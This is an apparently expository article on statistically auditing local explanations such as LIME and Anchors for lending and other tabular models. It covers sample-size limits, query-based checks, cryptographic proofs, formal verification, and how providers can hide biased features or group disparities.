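The lists are the roots of two polynomials that differ only in their constant term, so the two lists have the same first 11 moments. An auditor who sees at most 11 points in any box therefore learns nothing about which list the model uses. An accurate report must be between 48% and 52% for list A and between about 56% and 60% for list B. These ranges don't overlap, so any report is wrong for at least one of the lists.

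For these tolerances and a locality of one in a million, the formula rules out audits of up to about 2,100 points. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the guarantee requires about 39 trillion points. The number an auditor needs lies between these two figures. The lower figure is also conservative. Even with 300,000 points, the chance that any box holds 12 of them is below 1%, so the same construction would defeat an audit of that size.

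The limit does not apply to the loan audit. The theorem requires both tolerances to be below 1/48 and $\lambda$ to be below $\epsilon_2^2$, so it covers only localities below about one in 2,300. Even there it can be very weak, since with tolerances of 0.02 and a locality just under one in 2,500, it rules out only audits that use up to about 14 data points. An auditor who can tolerate an error of ten percentage points could also report 54% and be within that error for both lists.

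A further assumption about the population is, roughly, that at least one feature varies continuously. If every feature has only a few possible values, many people share each combination, and regions can't become arbitrarily small.

### Why regions shrink as features are added

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that regions are often tiny when a model has many features. In their main example, Theorem 5.1, a third of the inputs lie on each of three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions. The model puts the inner and outer spheres in one class and the middle sphere in the other. Gradient methods imply explanations with a ball-shaped region and a linear rule. Around any point on the outer sphere, such an explanation has either a local error of at least 1/6 or a region mass of at most $3^{1-d}$.

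The spheres are extremely close together. In 20 dimensions, the outer radius exceeds the middle one by less than one part in a million. A point on the middle sphere has neighbours just outside and just inside it that belong to the other class. A linear rule classifies the point and one of these neighbours correctly only if its flat boundary passes between them. Because the spheres curve away from the boundary, it separates only a narrow strip of such pairs, and the rule misclassifies one point in each remaining pair. Making the ball very small avoids the problem, but then it contains almost no data points.

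| Features | Largest region mass with a local error below 1/6 | Validation points to expect 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 81 | 2,430 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 | 590,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.16 billion | 35 billion |

In 20 dimensions, the auditor would need over a billion validation points to expect even one in the region.

The printed proof contains an error. It requires that a spherical cap extending 60 degrees from its centre cover at most $3^{1-d}$ of the sphere, but the lemma it cites gives the opposite inequality. In three dimensions, such a cap covers a quarter of the sphere, which exceeds the required bound of a ninth. The theorem still holds, because a ball that holds more than $3^{1-d}$ of the population must cut a cap of at least 19 degrees from one of the spheres, and the spheres are close enough together for linear rules to fail on caps of that size too.

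The example of three nearly touching spheres is artificial, but regions also shrink as rules gain conditions. Suppose the features are independent and each condition in a rule holds for half the population. A rule with ten conditions then has a region mass of about 0.1%, and a rule with twenty has a mass of about one in a million. For a rule with twenty conditions to keep a mass of 1%, each condition would have to hold for 79% of people. Real features are related, which often makes regions larger than this. For example, people with high incomes tend to have long credit histories, so a condition on credit history may exclude few of the people who meet a condition on income.

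### Region masses in practice

Ribeiro and colleagues measured the coverage of Anchors on real test records, so their 2018 figures estimate region mass. Each range in the table spans three models, and the neural network had the smallest average in each range.

| Data | Average region mass | Validation points to expect 30 in a region of that mass |
|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 16.6% to 28.6% | 105 to 180 |
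| Adult income | 7.6% to 10.7% | 280 to 395 |
| Reoffending after prison | 1.1% to 6.8% | 440 to 2,730 |

Any regulator could collect samples of this size. But the averages somewhat understate the data needed, because a few wide anchors can raise the average even when many are narrow. If half the anchors had a mass of 20% and half had 0.2%, the average would be about 10%, which suggests that 300 validation points are enough, but the narrow half would need 15,000. Very specific anchors do occur, such as the nine-condition anchor near the decision boundary.

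Ribeiro and colleagues also applied each LIME explanation to every test record, which gives a region mass of 100%. The explanation's predictions differed from the model's on 19% to 34% of the records on average. They then applied each explanation only where its predicted probability exceeded a cut-off, chosen so that LIME matched the average precision of Anchors. With these cut-offs, average coverage was between 1.5% and 21.6%. They tuned the cut-offs on the test records, so a provider who had to fix the region in advance would probably do worse. Still, these results suggest that some LIME explanations of tabular models could have regions large enough to audit.

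More recent papers also report coverage for Anchors, but an auditor can't use their figures as region masses. *MiSS* (Xing and Lagniez, 2026) reports 50.5% on a bank dataset with 16 features and 51.1% on a breast-cancer dataset with 30. Its coverage is the share of artificial samples that retain all the features in the rule. If the sampling keeps each feature half the time, any rule with a single condition scores about 50%, no matter how many real people meet that condition.

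The difference matters even more for text. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *MAnchors*, found that standard Anchors had an average coverage of 0.10 when explaining the language model Llama 3's sentiment classifications of movie reviews. For a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, coverage was 0.17 on another sentiment dataset and 0.50 on news articles. But they measured coverage on altered versions of the explained text, which keep many of its words. The average anchor for Llama 3 had 4.34 words. If four words each occur in 1% of real reviews, independently of one another, only one review in 100 million contains all four. An auditor who mistook 0.10 for the region mass would collect 300 reviews and probably find none in the region.

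Coverage also depends on how the provider runs the explainer. Yu and colleagues sped up Anchors by reusing parts of earlier explanations, which lengthened the average rule for Llama 3 to 5.39 words and lowered its coverage to 0.09. For Gemma on the sentiment task, coverage fell from 0.17 to 0.13. If region mass fell in the same proportion, an auditor would need about 30% more validation points.

### Whether outsiders can audit at all

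Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users are "never in the position to audit explanations", even if a non-governmental organisation coordinates them. They see a third party with more access to the model as the only way forward. Their abstract refers more cautiously to a "potentially exorbitant number of queries", particularly in high dimensions. Their theorems support this more cautious claim better than they support "never".

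The lower bound concerns the worst case. Every auditor fails on some model and explainer, but not necessarily on the lender's. In the proof's model, approvals and rejections are mixed almost at random within each box, whereas a credit model usually treats similar applicants alike. The proof's explainer tells everyone that the model approves applicants in their box, including the one in ten whom the model rejected, whereas Anchors never contradicts the decision it explains. The theorem therefore doesn't show that audits of ordinary models fail, though an auditor who distrusts the provider may not want to assume that the model is well behaved.

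Both theorems also use the smallest region mass, which can be unrepresentative of the explanations as a whole. Suppose 99% of applicants get regions with a mass of 2% and the remaining 1% get regions with a mass of one in a million. The locality is then one in a million, and with the tolerances from the loan example the guarantee requires about 36 billion validation points. But with only 2,000 points, about 40 would fall in each of the larger regions, and the auditor could estimate the failure rate for 99% of applicants. The other 1% could change the overall rate by at most one percentage point.

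Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's pessimism is more justified if the provider is dishonest. A lender that knows which explanations are bad can give exactly those applicants tiny regions, which leaves the explanations that most need checking undecided. The auditor would notice that many explanations were undecided but couldn't show that they were wrong.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that Anchors can give "auditable" explanations for tabular data with few features, and the figures from 2018 are consistent with this. At the average region masses for the Lending Club loans, 200 pooled decisions would put 33 to 57 validation points in a typical region, enough for an organised group of borrowers to reach verdicts on many explanations. For the Adult data, 200 decisions would put only 15 to 21 points in a typical region, so a group would need two or three times as many decisions. Finding a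 representative set of borrowers may be harder than finding enough of them.

For images, even a million validation photographs would probably leave nearly every Anchors explanation undecided. Anchors explains an image by keeping some patches of pixels and superimposing other pictures on the rest, and hardly any natural photograph contains the same patches in the same places.

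## What to do when regions hold too few held-out points

Fifty of the regulator's 200 explanations had fewer than 30 validation points in their regions. The regulator can collect more decisions, query the model directly, ask the lender for a cryptographic proof, or examine the model itself. Each option requires more access than the one before, and they don't all measure the same thing.

### With decisions and explanations only

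The most direct remedy is to collect more decisions. The regulator needs only the inputs and the model's outputs for more applicants, not more explanations. All the decisions must come from the same version of the same model, so another lender's files don't help. Even with ten times as many validation points, about 12 of the 50 explanations would remain undecided.

It takes less work for the regulator to send the lender the 50 regions and request every archived application that falls inside them. If the archive holds 100,000 applications, applicant C's region probably contains several hundred, compared with 12 in the regulator's sample. However, the lender could leave out the files on which the rule fails. As a partial check, the regulator can confirm that the lender's files include all 12 it already has, with the same decisions.

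Better statistical methods can't, in general, make up for the missing points. Bressan and colleagues support this with a result about constant rules. They treat the inputs as a graph whose links represent the neighbourhoods. The hard cases are graphs with a large independence number, meaning that many inputs have no links between them.

A few held-out points per region can still limit how many explanations could fail. Of the 50 undecided explanations, 38 have at least three held-out points. Each one's share of disagreements is a noisy but unbiased estimate of its local error, so the average of these shares is a reasonable estimate of the average local error. If that average is 3%, at most 11 of the 38 can have a local error above 10%, because 12 would push the average above 3%. Even if the other 12 undecided explanations all fail, and 27 have already failed, the failure rate among the 200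 is at most (27 + 11 + 12)/200, or 25%, compared with the earlier bound of 38.5%. This ignores sampling error in the average and in the 150 existing verdicts.

The regulator can also ask the lender for explanations with wider regions. Koriche and colleagues describe an approved applicant whose explanation needs six conditions, including citizenship and time in employment, to guarantee approval. If the explanation kept only two conditions, an income of at least 65,000 and a debt-to-income ratio of at most 30%, the model would reject 2% of the people who meet them. If each condition held for half the population, independently of the others, dropping four would raise the share of the population in the region from 1.6% to 25%. The regulator would then need 120 validation points instead of 1,920 to expect 30 in the region.

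A wider region usually contains more exceptions, and the new verdict does not apply to the narrow explanation that the applicant originally received. This option therefore makes most sense if the lender will give its customers the wider explanations from then on.

If neither remedy is available, the regulator can limit the verdict to applicants whose regions are large enough:

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\left[\, L(x) > \gamma \;\middle|\; \Lambda(x) \ge \lambda_0 \,\right]$$

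With 1,800 validation points and a minimum count of 30, the cut-off $\lambda_0$ is about 1.7%. The regulator would report that about 18% of the explanations covering at least that share of the population fail, and that 25% of all explanations are too narrow to check. The 95% Wilson interval for the second figure is 19.5% to 31.4%.

Limiting the verdict to the decided cases requires no extra data, but the report should describe who is left out. If self-employed people make up 10% of the decided cases and 40% of the undecided ones, the report should say that the audit has tested few of their explanations. A lender could still hide its worst explanations in narrow regions, so the regulator should also cap the share of explanations whose regions are too narrow to check.

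### Asking the model about new inputs

Query access lets the auditor submit its own inputs and see the model's outputs. The best use of this access is to label real records. Suppose the regulator has 20,000 loan applications from a credit bureau, without this lender's decisions. About 130 would fall in C's region, and the regulator could query the model on only those. A region with less mass still requires more records, but not more queries, and the audit still measures the local error among real people.

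When a region holds too few real records, the auditor can generate inputs inside it. A region with a mass of one in a million then needs no more queries than one with a mass of 10%. At about 140 queries per region, the number calculated earlier for a reasonably precise estimate, the 50 undecided explanations would take 7,000 queries. Finding 140 real applicants in the one-in-a-million region would take about 140 million files. Generating a separate set of inputs for each explanation also prevents one odd decision by the model from affecting several verdicts.

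However, the auditor is now measuring a different quantity. If $Q_x$ is the distribution of the generated inputs, the audit estimates

$$L_Q(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim Q_x}\left[\, g_x(x') \neq f(x') \,\right]$$

This can differ from the local error among real applicants by as much as the total variation distance between the two distributions:

$$\left|L_Q(x) - L(x)\right| \;\le\; \sup_A \left|\,Q_x(A) - \mu(A \mid R_x)\,\right|$$

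The right-hand side is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities over all sets of inputs $A$. If a share $v$ of the generated inputs could never occur in reality, this difference is at least $v$.

In Burger's test on the Adult data, about 73% of the records made with random noise were physically impossible. He used five numerical features, including capital gains and losses, and generated 5,000 inputs around each of 250 records with each of three methods. Independent Gaussian noise broke a physical constraint in 72.9% of the generated records, and preserving the correlations between features didn't help (73.2%). Drawing real records from the 150 nearest neighbours produced no violations.

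Both Gaussian methods fail because they generate impossible records. If a person has no capital gains and no capital losses, independent symmetric noise makes each value negative half the time, so at least one is negative three-quarters of the time. These records can make a bad explanation look accurate. Suppose 73% of the generated inputs are impossible and the rule matches the model on all of them, but the rule is wrong on 20% of the possible inputs. The measured error is then only 5.4%, and the explanation passes at a threshold of 10%.

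Discarding impossible records before querying the model isn't enough. In this example, continuous noise almost never leaves a value at exactly zero, so the remaining records would all have both a capital gain and a capital loss. Hardly any of them would resemble the person with neither.

Generated records can also be possible but unusual. In another test, Burger used six Adult features that did not include capital gains or losses, and only 0.2% of the records from LIME's own generator broke a physical constraint. A separate check flagged records as unusual if they were farther from their nearest real neighbours than about 90% of real records are. It flagged 10.1% of real held-out records, as expected, but 35.9% of the generated ones.

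A low rate on this check doesn't prove that the records are realistic. When Burger took real neighbours and shuffled each feature separately, the check flagged only 4.8% of the resulting records, although shuffling can pair "husband" with "never married". How much such relationships matter depends on the data. In a breast-cancer dataset, the radius and perimeter of cell nuclei are almost perfectly correlated. Adding independent noise to both made 66.4% of records unusual, compared with 11.7% for noise that preserved the correlation. For radius and texture, which are only weakly correlated, the rates were 7.5% and 7.3%.

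More generally, a model can behave differently on artificial inputs than on real ones.

Resampling whole records from the region is safe, but it adds no information if the auditor already has the model's decisions on them. A reasonable compromise is to start from real applicants just outside the region and change only the features that keep them out. For example, if the region ends at an income of 60,000, slightly lowering the income of an applicant who earns 62,000 produces a plausible new input. The auditor should then remove impossible records and compare the rest with real ones.

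The regulator can test its generator on the 150 explanations that already have verdicts. If their average local error is 9% on real applicants but 5% on generated ones, the generated inputs make the explanations look more accurate than they are. If the two averages are close, that gives some support for using the generator on the other 50, although it may work worst in narrow regions.

Generated inputs are sometimes the right choice. For example, an applicant may ask what would happen if her income fell by 5,000 and nothing else changed, which is a question about a hypothetical person. Burger recommends stating when the test inputs are hypothetical.

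Query access also requires some trust in the answers, because the lender could answer the auditor's queries with a different model. The regulator can include archived applications among the queries and check whether the answers match the earlier decisions. A lender that recognises those applications could still use a different model for the other queries.

### Searching for a region where the explanation holds

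An auditor with query access can also run the box search of Dhurandhar and colleagues, who call the resulting box a trust region. The search works with the model's score instead of its class, and they define the fidelity at an input $x'$ as

$$1 - \left|\,s(x') - g_x(x')\,\right|$$

where $s$ is the model's score and $g_x$ is the explanation's estimate of it. The search accepts a box if up to $Q$ sampled inputs all have a fidelity of at least $\theta$. It then tries a box twice as wide or, if a wider box has already failed, one halfway to that limit. After a failure, it tries a box halfway between the last accepted one and the one that failed. After $Z$ boxes, it reports the widest one accepted.

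Each new round queries only the part outside the last accepted box. In their main experiments, Dhurandhar and colleagues set $\theta$ to 0.75 and $Z$ to 10, and varied $Q$ from 10 to 10,000. The search therefore used at most 100,000 queries per explanation.

Three ways of choosing the inputs were tested. The simplest draws them uniformly. Another scatters starting points over the box and samples around each, using more starting points in each round. The adaptive version repeatedly drops the half of the starting points where nearby fidelity is highest and uses its remaining queries around the others. Uniform sampling was enough for up to about 100 features, while the adaptive version did best with tens of thousands of features.

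The bound on the chance of missing a low-fidelity patch, $e^{-Qp}$ for uniform sampling, depends on the share $p$ of the sampled space that the patch fills, which is not known in advance. Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate $p$ from the fidelities they sampled. This is a weak point, because queries that miss a small bad patch provide little information about its size.

In an artificial test with ten features, the correct half-width was 0.1. With 10,000 queries per box, the uniform and adaptive versions found 0.1 on average. The other version found 0.117, so it accepted inputs where the explanation was not good enough. With only ten queries per box, the adaptive version found 0.142. The results can also vary between runs.

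Dhurandhar and colleagues also tried the search on a credit dataset with 23 features. LIME's regions were typically much wider than SHAP's, but for one borrower, LIME's fidelity was below 0.75 even at the explained input, so its explanation had no trust region. On average, explanations computed for other people inside a trust region shared 85% of their five most important features with the original explanation, compared with 77% for people outside.

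If the lender can guarantee that the model's score never changes by more than $l$ per unit of distance, part of the region needs no queries. For a linear explanation with weights $w$ that is exact at $x$, fidelity is at least $\theta$ for every input within a distance of

$$\frac{1-\theta}{\lVert w \rVert + l}$$

With $\theta = 0.75$, $\lVert w \rVert = 0.5$ and $l = 2$, that distance is 0.1.

A trust region allows no exceptions, whereas an audit with a threshold of 10% allows a few. One strange input in a corner can therefore shrink the box, even if no real applicant resembles it. On the other hand, a fidelity of 0.75 allows the explanation's score to be off by 25 percentage points, which is enough to reverse many decisions. A wide box can also contain almost no real applicants, which the auditor can check with unlabelled records.

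### Explanations with a built-in error bound

The provider could also issue explanations that come with a bound on their error. The linear explanations of Koriche and colleagues use at most $k$ yes-or-no features and must reproduce the model's output at the explained input. For a classifier, their "relevance error" is the share of inputs with the same weighted sum as the explained input, and so in the same region, that get a different decision.

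Koriche and colleagues generate inputs by independently keeping or flipping each feature of the original input. They keep a feature with probability $1/(1+e^{-\sigma})$, so a larger $\sigma$ keeps the inputs closer to the original. An input that keeps all $k$ features used by the explanation always falls in the region, so the region contains at least a share $(1+e^{-\sigma})^{-k}$ of the generated inputs, however few real people it contains. For $k = 5$ and $\sigma = 1$, this minimum is about 21%.

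This minimum share leads to a bound. If the region holds 21% of the inputs, the average error inside it can't exceed the average error over all the inputs divided by 0.21. In general,

$$\text{relevance error} \;\le\; (1+e^{-\sigma})^k \times \text{fidelity error}$$

where the fidelity error is the average squared gap between the linear explanation and the model over all the generated inputs, scaled so that confusing the two classes counts as 1.

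With 100 features, $k = 5$, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the theory requires about 2.9 million queries for one explanation. Koriche and colleagues used 5,000 queries in their main comparison, which covered ten inputs from each of 16 datasets. Their faster algorithm took less than 0.15 seconds per explanation. An exact solver proved its answer optimal on every dataset with up to 69 yes-or-no features, but usually timed out on larger ones. Both methods consistently had lower relevance error than LIME.

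The bound was too loose to be useful for classification. With $k = 5$ and $\sigma = 1$, it multiplies the fidelity error by about 4.8. The average fidelity error on Adult was 0.152, so the bound allows a relevance error of 73%. Even on the most favourable classification dataset, it allows about 50%. An auditor would do better to count the disagreements among the generated inputs inside the region. Of 5,000 inputs, at least about 1,040 should fall there, which is plenty for a precise estimate.

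That estimate would still describe generated inputs, which can be very unrealistic here. Koriche and colleagues divide most numerical features into four bands and give each band its own yes-or-no feature. Flipping these features independently can therefore put an applicant in two income bands, or in none. At $\sigma = 1$, only about 40% of generated inputs have exactly one income band.

### Proof that the explanation was computed as promised

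A provider can also prove that it followed an agreed procedure without revealing its model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system for LIME. The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them, so it can't later switch models undetected. With each explanation, it then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the recipient that a calculation is correct while keeping its private inputs secret.

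The proof covers each step of LIME. The lender and the customer each contribute a random number used to generate LIME's artificial inputs, so the lender can't rerun the sampling until it gets a convenient explanation. The proof also shows that the committed model produced the outputs for those inputs and that the linear explanation is close to the best fit. Checking that it is close takes less computation than repeating the fit inside the proof.

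Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three datasets about income and credit, with 14 to 23 features. For neural networks and standard LIME with 300 artificial inputs, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check, and was at most 13 kilobytes. A variant called BorderLIME first finds a nearby input with the opposite decision and explains the model there. In one comparison, its proofs took 4.85 minutes to generate, while those for standard LIME took 1.17 minutes.

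The models were very small. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and the random forests had five or six trees. Converting the networks to the number format the proof system needs lowered their accuracy by about one percentage point.

A proof works for a single customer, however small the region's mass, and it rules out some kinds of cheating that an audit can miss. But it doesn't measure local error. LIME can run exactly as promised and still produce a rule that disagrees with the model on 20% of nearby applicants. Yadav and colleagues point out that a lender could also train a biased model to produce innocent-looking explanations, and the proof would still verify.

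The two approaches work well together. A commitment assures the regulator that it is querying the model that made the decisions, as long as the lender proves each answer. The lender could in principle also prove the rule's error on newly generated inputs, since the system already proves the model's outputs on 300 of them.

### Verifying the explanation against the model itself

The third-party auditor that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call for might get the model's full specification, or even its training data. With the specification, the auditor can make unlimited queries without having to trust the lender's answers and, for some models, can prove that an explanation has no exceptions. The training data may supply real records for narrow regions.

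*Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2023) used neural-network verifiers for this purpose. A verifier is a program that either proves that a property of a network holds for every input in a given set or finds a counterexample. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) defines an explanation as a set of features, which is "sufficient" if the model's decision stays the same whenever those features keep their values and the others vary within a chosen distance.

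To find a short explanation, the program starts with all the features fixed and tries letting them vary one at a time. Suppose it lets the applicant's debt vary. If the verifier proves that no permitted amount of debt changes the approval, the program drops debt from the explanation. If the verifier finds an amount that leads to rejection, debt stays. The final explanation is minimal, meaning that removing any remaining feature would make it insufficient.

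A verified explanation has exactly zero local error within its region, whatever the population. The main drawback is computing time. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) handled networks with hundreds of thousands of neurons, but they had been trained to make their robustness easy to prove, and the method works only on piecewise-linear networks. *FAME* (2026) produced explanations for a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10's small images, where exact methods are impractical. Its explanations can include unnecessary features, and it computes an upper bound on how many.

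*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses the structure of a simpler kind of model, which adds up the outputs of a separate small network for each feature. This reduces the number of verifier calls from linear or exponential in the number of features to logarithmic. The paper acknowledges that verification in general doesn't yet scale to state-of-the-art models. It may well be feasible for a credit model with a few dozen inputs, but not for a large language model.

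A proven explanation can also cover almost nobody. If it fixes the applicant's income at exactly 46,000, it doesn't apply to someone who earns 46,100. It may also allow the other features to vary only slightly. Because a single exception makes an explanation insufficient, the method tends to keep many features, as in the loan example with six conditions.

Calculating a nonzero local error exactly can be hard even with full access to the model. Koriche and colleagues explain that even deciding whether a given explanation's error is below a threshold can be about as hard as deciding whether most assignments satisfy a complex logical formula. So an auditor who can tolerate a few exceptions should still estimate the error from a sample, preferably of real records.

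| Access | Method | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions and explanations | More decisions, ideally from inside narrow regions | The local error among real applicants |
| Decisions and explanations | Explanations with wider regions | The local error of the new explanations, not the old ones |
| Decisions and explanations | A verdict limited to large regions | The failure rate for the applicants covered |
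| Queries | The model's outputs on real, unlabelled records | The local error among real applicants |
| Queries | The model's outputs on generated inputs | The local error among generated inputs |
| Queries | Trust-region search | A box that is unlikely to contain a large low-fidelity patch |
| Queries | Probabilistic linear explanations | A bound, often loose, on the error among generated inputs |
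| The provider's cooperation | Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs | That the provider ran LIME as promised on the committed model |
| The full model | Formal verification | That the explanation has no exceptions in its region, if the model is small enough |

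## What a low failure rate does and does not show

Suppose a second lender does much better than the first. The regulator reaches a verdict on 150 of its explanations at a threshold of 10%, and only 3 fail, a failure rate of 2% with a 95% Wilson interval from 0.7% to 5.7%. If we set aside the undecided explanations and the noise in each verdict, few of the lender's rules disagree with its model on more than a tenth of the people in their regions. The lender would need separate checks to support broader claims, such as that its explanations give the real reasons for its decisions or that they work equally well for all its customers.

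### When a constant rule would pass too

Applicant B's explanation passed the first audit, but a rule that approved everyone in B's region would have made just as few errors. The second lender's low failure rate may also come from regions where almost everyone gets the same decision. The regulator can check this by replacing each local rule with the more common decision in its region and running the audit again. If these constant predictions also have a failure rate of about 2%, the lender can't attribute its low rate to its rules.

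Burger's Target-Model Skill makes the same comparison for each explanation. In his half-moons test, average skill rose from 0.26 near the explained points to 0.58 at distances between 0.3 and 0.7, and to 0.79 beyond 0.7.

An auditor who reports an average skill should explain how they calculated it. Applicants A and B in the first audit had skills of 0.5 and 0, which average 0.25. Adding up the two applicants' local errors before dividing gives 0.44. Burger averaged the individual scores, which can be extreme when the reference makes few errors. For example, a rule with four errors has a skill of −3 if the reference has only one. The median is therefore safer than the mean.

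The useful part of an anchor is its box, so an auditor of Anchors should compare the model's approval rate inside the box with the rate outside it. Skill is the wrong test because an anchor's rule always makes the same prediction, so it can't beat the best constant prediction. If the model approves 97% of applicants inside the box and 60% outside, the box's conditions pick out people whom the model treats differently. If it approves 96% outside, the conditions hardly matter.

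### Rules with the same error can name different features

Suppose the applicants in a region who earn more than 40,000 are exactly those who owe less than 6,000. The rules "approve if income exceeds 40,000" and "approve if debt is below 6,000" then make the same predictions for everyone there, so they have the same local error in the audit. But a rejected applicant would try to earn more after reading the first rule and pay off debt after reading the second.

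Burger tested how often something like this happens with LIME. For each of 250 records in the Adult data, he fitted a linear rule to 1,500 samples drawn from the 150 nearest training records. He then refitted the rule after shuffling some of the features, which keeps each feature's values but breaks the links between features. He scored every rule on the same 50 held-out neighbours and compared its largest coefficient with that of the original rule. The original rule had a mean squared error of 0.00642.

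| Samples for the new rule | Cases where the top feature changed | Mean squared error on held-out records |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh draw of whole records | 8.0% | 0.00642 |
| Numerical features shuffled | 16.4% | 0.00641 |
| Categorical features shuffled | 17.6% | 0.00658 |
| All features shuffled | 20.4% | 0.00656 |
| LIME's own generator | 90.0% | 0.01718 |

Shuffling at least doubled the rate at which the top feature changed but barely affected the error, so an audit of predictions would have missed the difference. The last row is harder to interpret because LIME's own generator also samples from a much wider population and its rules were less faithful.

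Burger points out that when two rules disagree about the top feature, neither is necessarily wrong. If the model isn't linear, different linear rules can capture different aspects of it. But the lender shouldn't tell an applicant that income mattered most if a rerun would have put debt first. The regulator can ask the lender to rerun the explainer several times on the audited applications and report how often the top feature changes. If it changes often, the lender should stop ranking features, even if every rule passes.

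### A faithful rule can conceal what the model uses

A provider can also exploit this freedom deliberately. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender but ignored previous time in jail and missed court dates. They wrote three sets of rules to explain the model, all highly faithful to it but using different features. In the main study, 41 law students each saw either the model itself or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

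| What the students saw | Agreement with the model | Students who would deploy it |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender, jail and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with jail and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Each row covers only about ten students, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap between the first two rows and the last two is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The students trusted the model when the explanation left out race and gender, even though the instructions warned them that the rules showed only correlations.

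These explanations described the whole model, but the problem also affects local ones. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof, a forbidden feature and an acceptable one always have the same value. The model uses the forbidden feature and the explanation uses the acceptable one, so they make the same prediction for everyone who could ever apply. The local error is therefore zero in every region, and no number of validation points can reveal the substitution.

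With query access, the regulator can submit the same application twice, changing only the forbidden feature. If the decision changes, the model uses that feature. Without queries, the regulator has to rely on people for whom the two features differ. Suppose they differ for 3% of the people in a region. The substitute rule then has a local error of 3% and passes, but all its errors fall on those people. In a region with 60 validation points, that is about two people, so the regulator should pool the disagreements from all regions and look for what they have in common.

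An auditor can also ask for explanations broken down by the sensitive feature. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students explore the bail model this way, and only one trusted it.

### Groups with worse explanations

In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations are less faithful for some groups than for others. They split each of four datasets, using 50% to train a neural network and a logistic regression (a simpler model with a straight decision boundary), 30% to fit explanations, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. The table gives their results for LIME in percentage points of agreement with the model.

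| Data and groups | Neural network: worst group's shortfall from the average | Neural network: average gap between groups | Logistic regression: average gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 6.9 | 20.6 | 2.4 |
| Passing the bar exam, by race (five groups) | 21.4 | 12.2 | 1.5 |
| Death in intensive care, by sex | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending, by race (two groups) | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.3 |

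The group with the worst explanations need not be a minority. About a third of the people in the income data are women. If women had the worse explanations, the 20.6-point gap between women and men would put them nearly 14 points below the average. The measured shortfall was only 6.9 points, so men must have had the worse explanations.

Balagopalan and colleagues scored each LIME rule on the person it explained, not on that person's neighbours, so their figures reflect how often a rule contradicts the decision it should explain. Gaps in local error could be larger or smaller. SHAP had no gaps when it used every feature, because its scores then add up to the model's output. With fewer features, gaps appeared for SHAP and widened for LIME. This matters because lenders tend to give customers short explanations. Fitting LIME a second time, with more weight on the samples it had got wrong, narrowed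 the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets but didn't always close them.

The second lender's 2% failure rate could hide a gap like this. Suppose 15 of the 150 decided explanations went to self-employed applicants, and all three failures were among them. Their failure rate would be 20%, compared with 0% for everyone else. But with only 15 explanations, the 95% Wilson interval for the self-employed rate runs from 7% to 45%.

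The regulator can narrow the interval by deliberately auditing more self-employed applicants. With 150 decided explanations and the same failure rate, the interval would run from 14% to 27%. The regulator then has to weight the groups by their real sizes when calculating the overall rate. Without weighting, 30 failures among 150 self-employed applicants and none among 135 others would give 10.5%, but if a tenth of all applicants are self-employed, the correct figure is still 2%. The validation points should remain a random sample, because they represent everyone in a region.

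As with the regions and the threshold, the regulator should fix the groups before seeing the results.

### What a tested explanation says about a complex model

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* raises a more basic objection. Suppose an applicant knows only that the model belongs to some class of functions $\mathcal{F}$, such as all decision trees. Her decision rules out the functions that would have decided her case differently and leaves a smaller set, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. The explanation may rule out more and leave $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$. The paper calls the explanation informative if, with positive probability over a random sample $S$ of people,

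$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S$$

where $|_S$ restricts each function to the people in $S$. In other words, the explanation must rule out at least one combination of outputs for other people that was possible before.

Many explanations fail this test when the class is rich. A gradient is uninformative if the applicant knows only that the model is differentiable, because the slope could change immediately beyond her input. It becomes informative if she also knows limits on how steep the model is and how fast its slope can change. SHAP scores are informative for decision trees of limited depth but not for trees of unlimited depth. The same is true of anchors with a precision below 100%, and collecting more of them doesn't help if their boxes don't overlap.

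The result for anchors is the most relevant to an audit. Suppose an anchor predicts approval with 95% precision, and ten other people fall in its box. A deep enough tree could reject all ten and still approve 95% of the box, because ten isolated points have no probability mass in a continuous population. The anchor is therefore compatible with any combination of decisions about those ten people.

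However, this definition counts only what the applicant can rule out with certainty. If the ten people are drawn at random from the box, the chance that the model rejects all of them is $0.05^{10}$, or about one in ten trillion. The paper leaves such high-probability arguments to future work, but they are the kind that a held-out audit supports. Requiring certainty also means, oddly, that a perfect anchor covering one person in a billion counts as informative, while an anchor with 99.9% precision covering a third of the population does not.

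The objection is stronger when it concerns one particular person. A rejected applicant who plans to reapply with an income of 42,000 is not a random draw from the region, and no error rate can rule out that a sufficiently complex model could make an exception of him. The paper recommends giving recipients additional information about the model, such as its complexity. For a model made of decision trees, the lender could disclose the trees' maximum depth.

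### When the result expires

An audit result applies to one version of the model and one population, and either can change without the auditor's knowledge. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm under study changed without notice.

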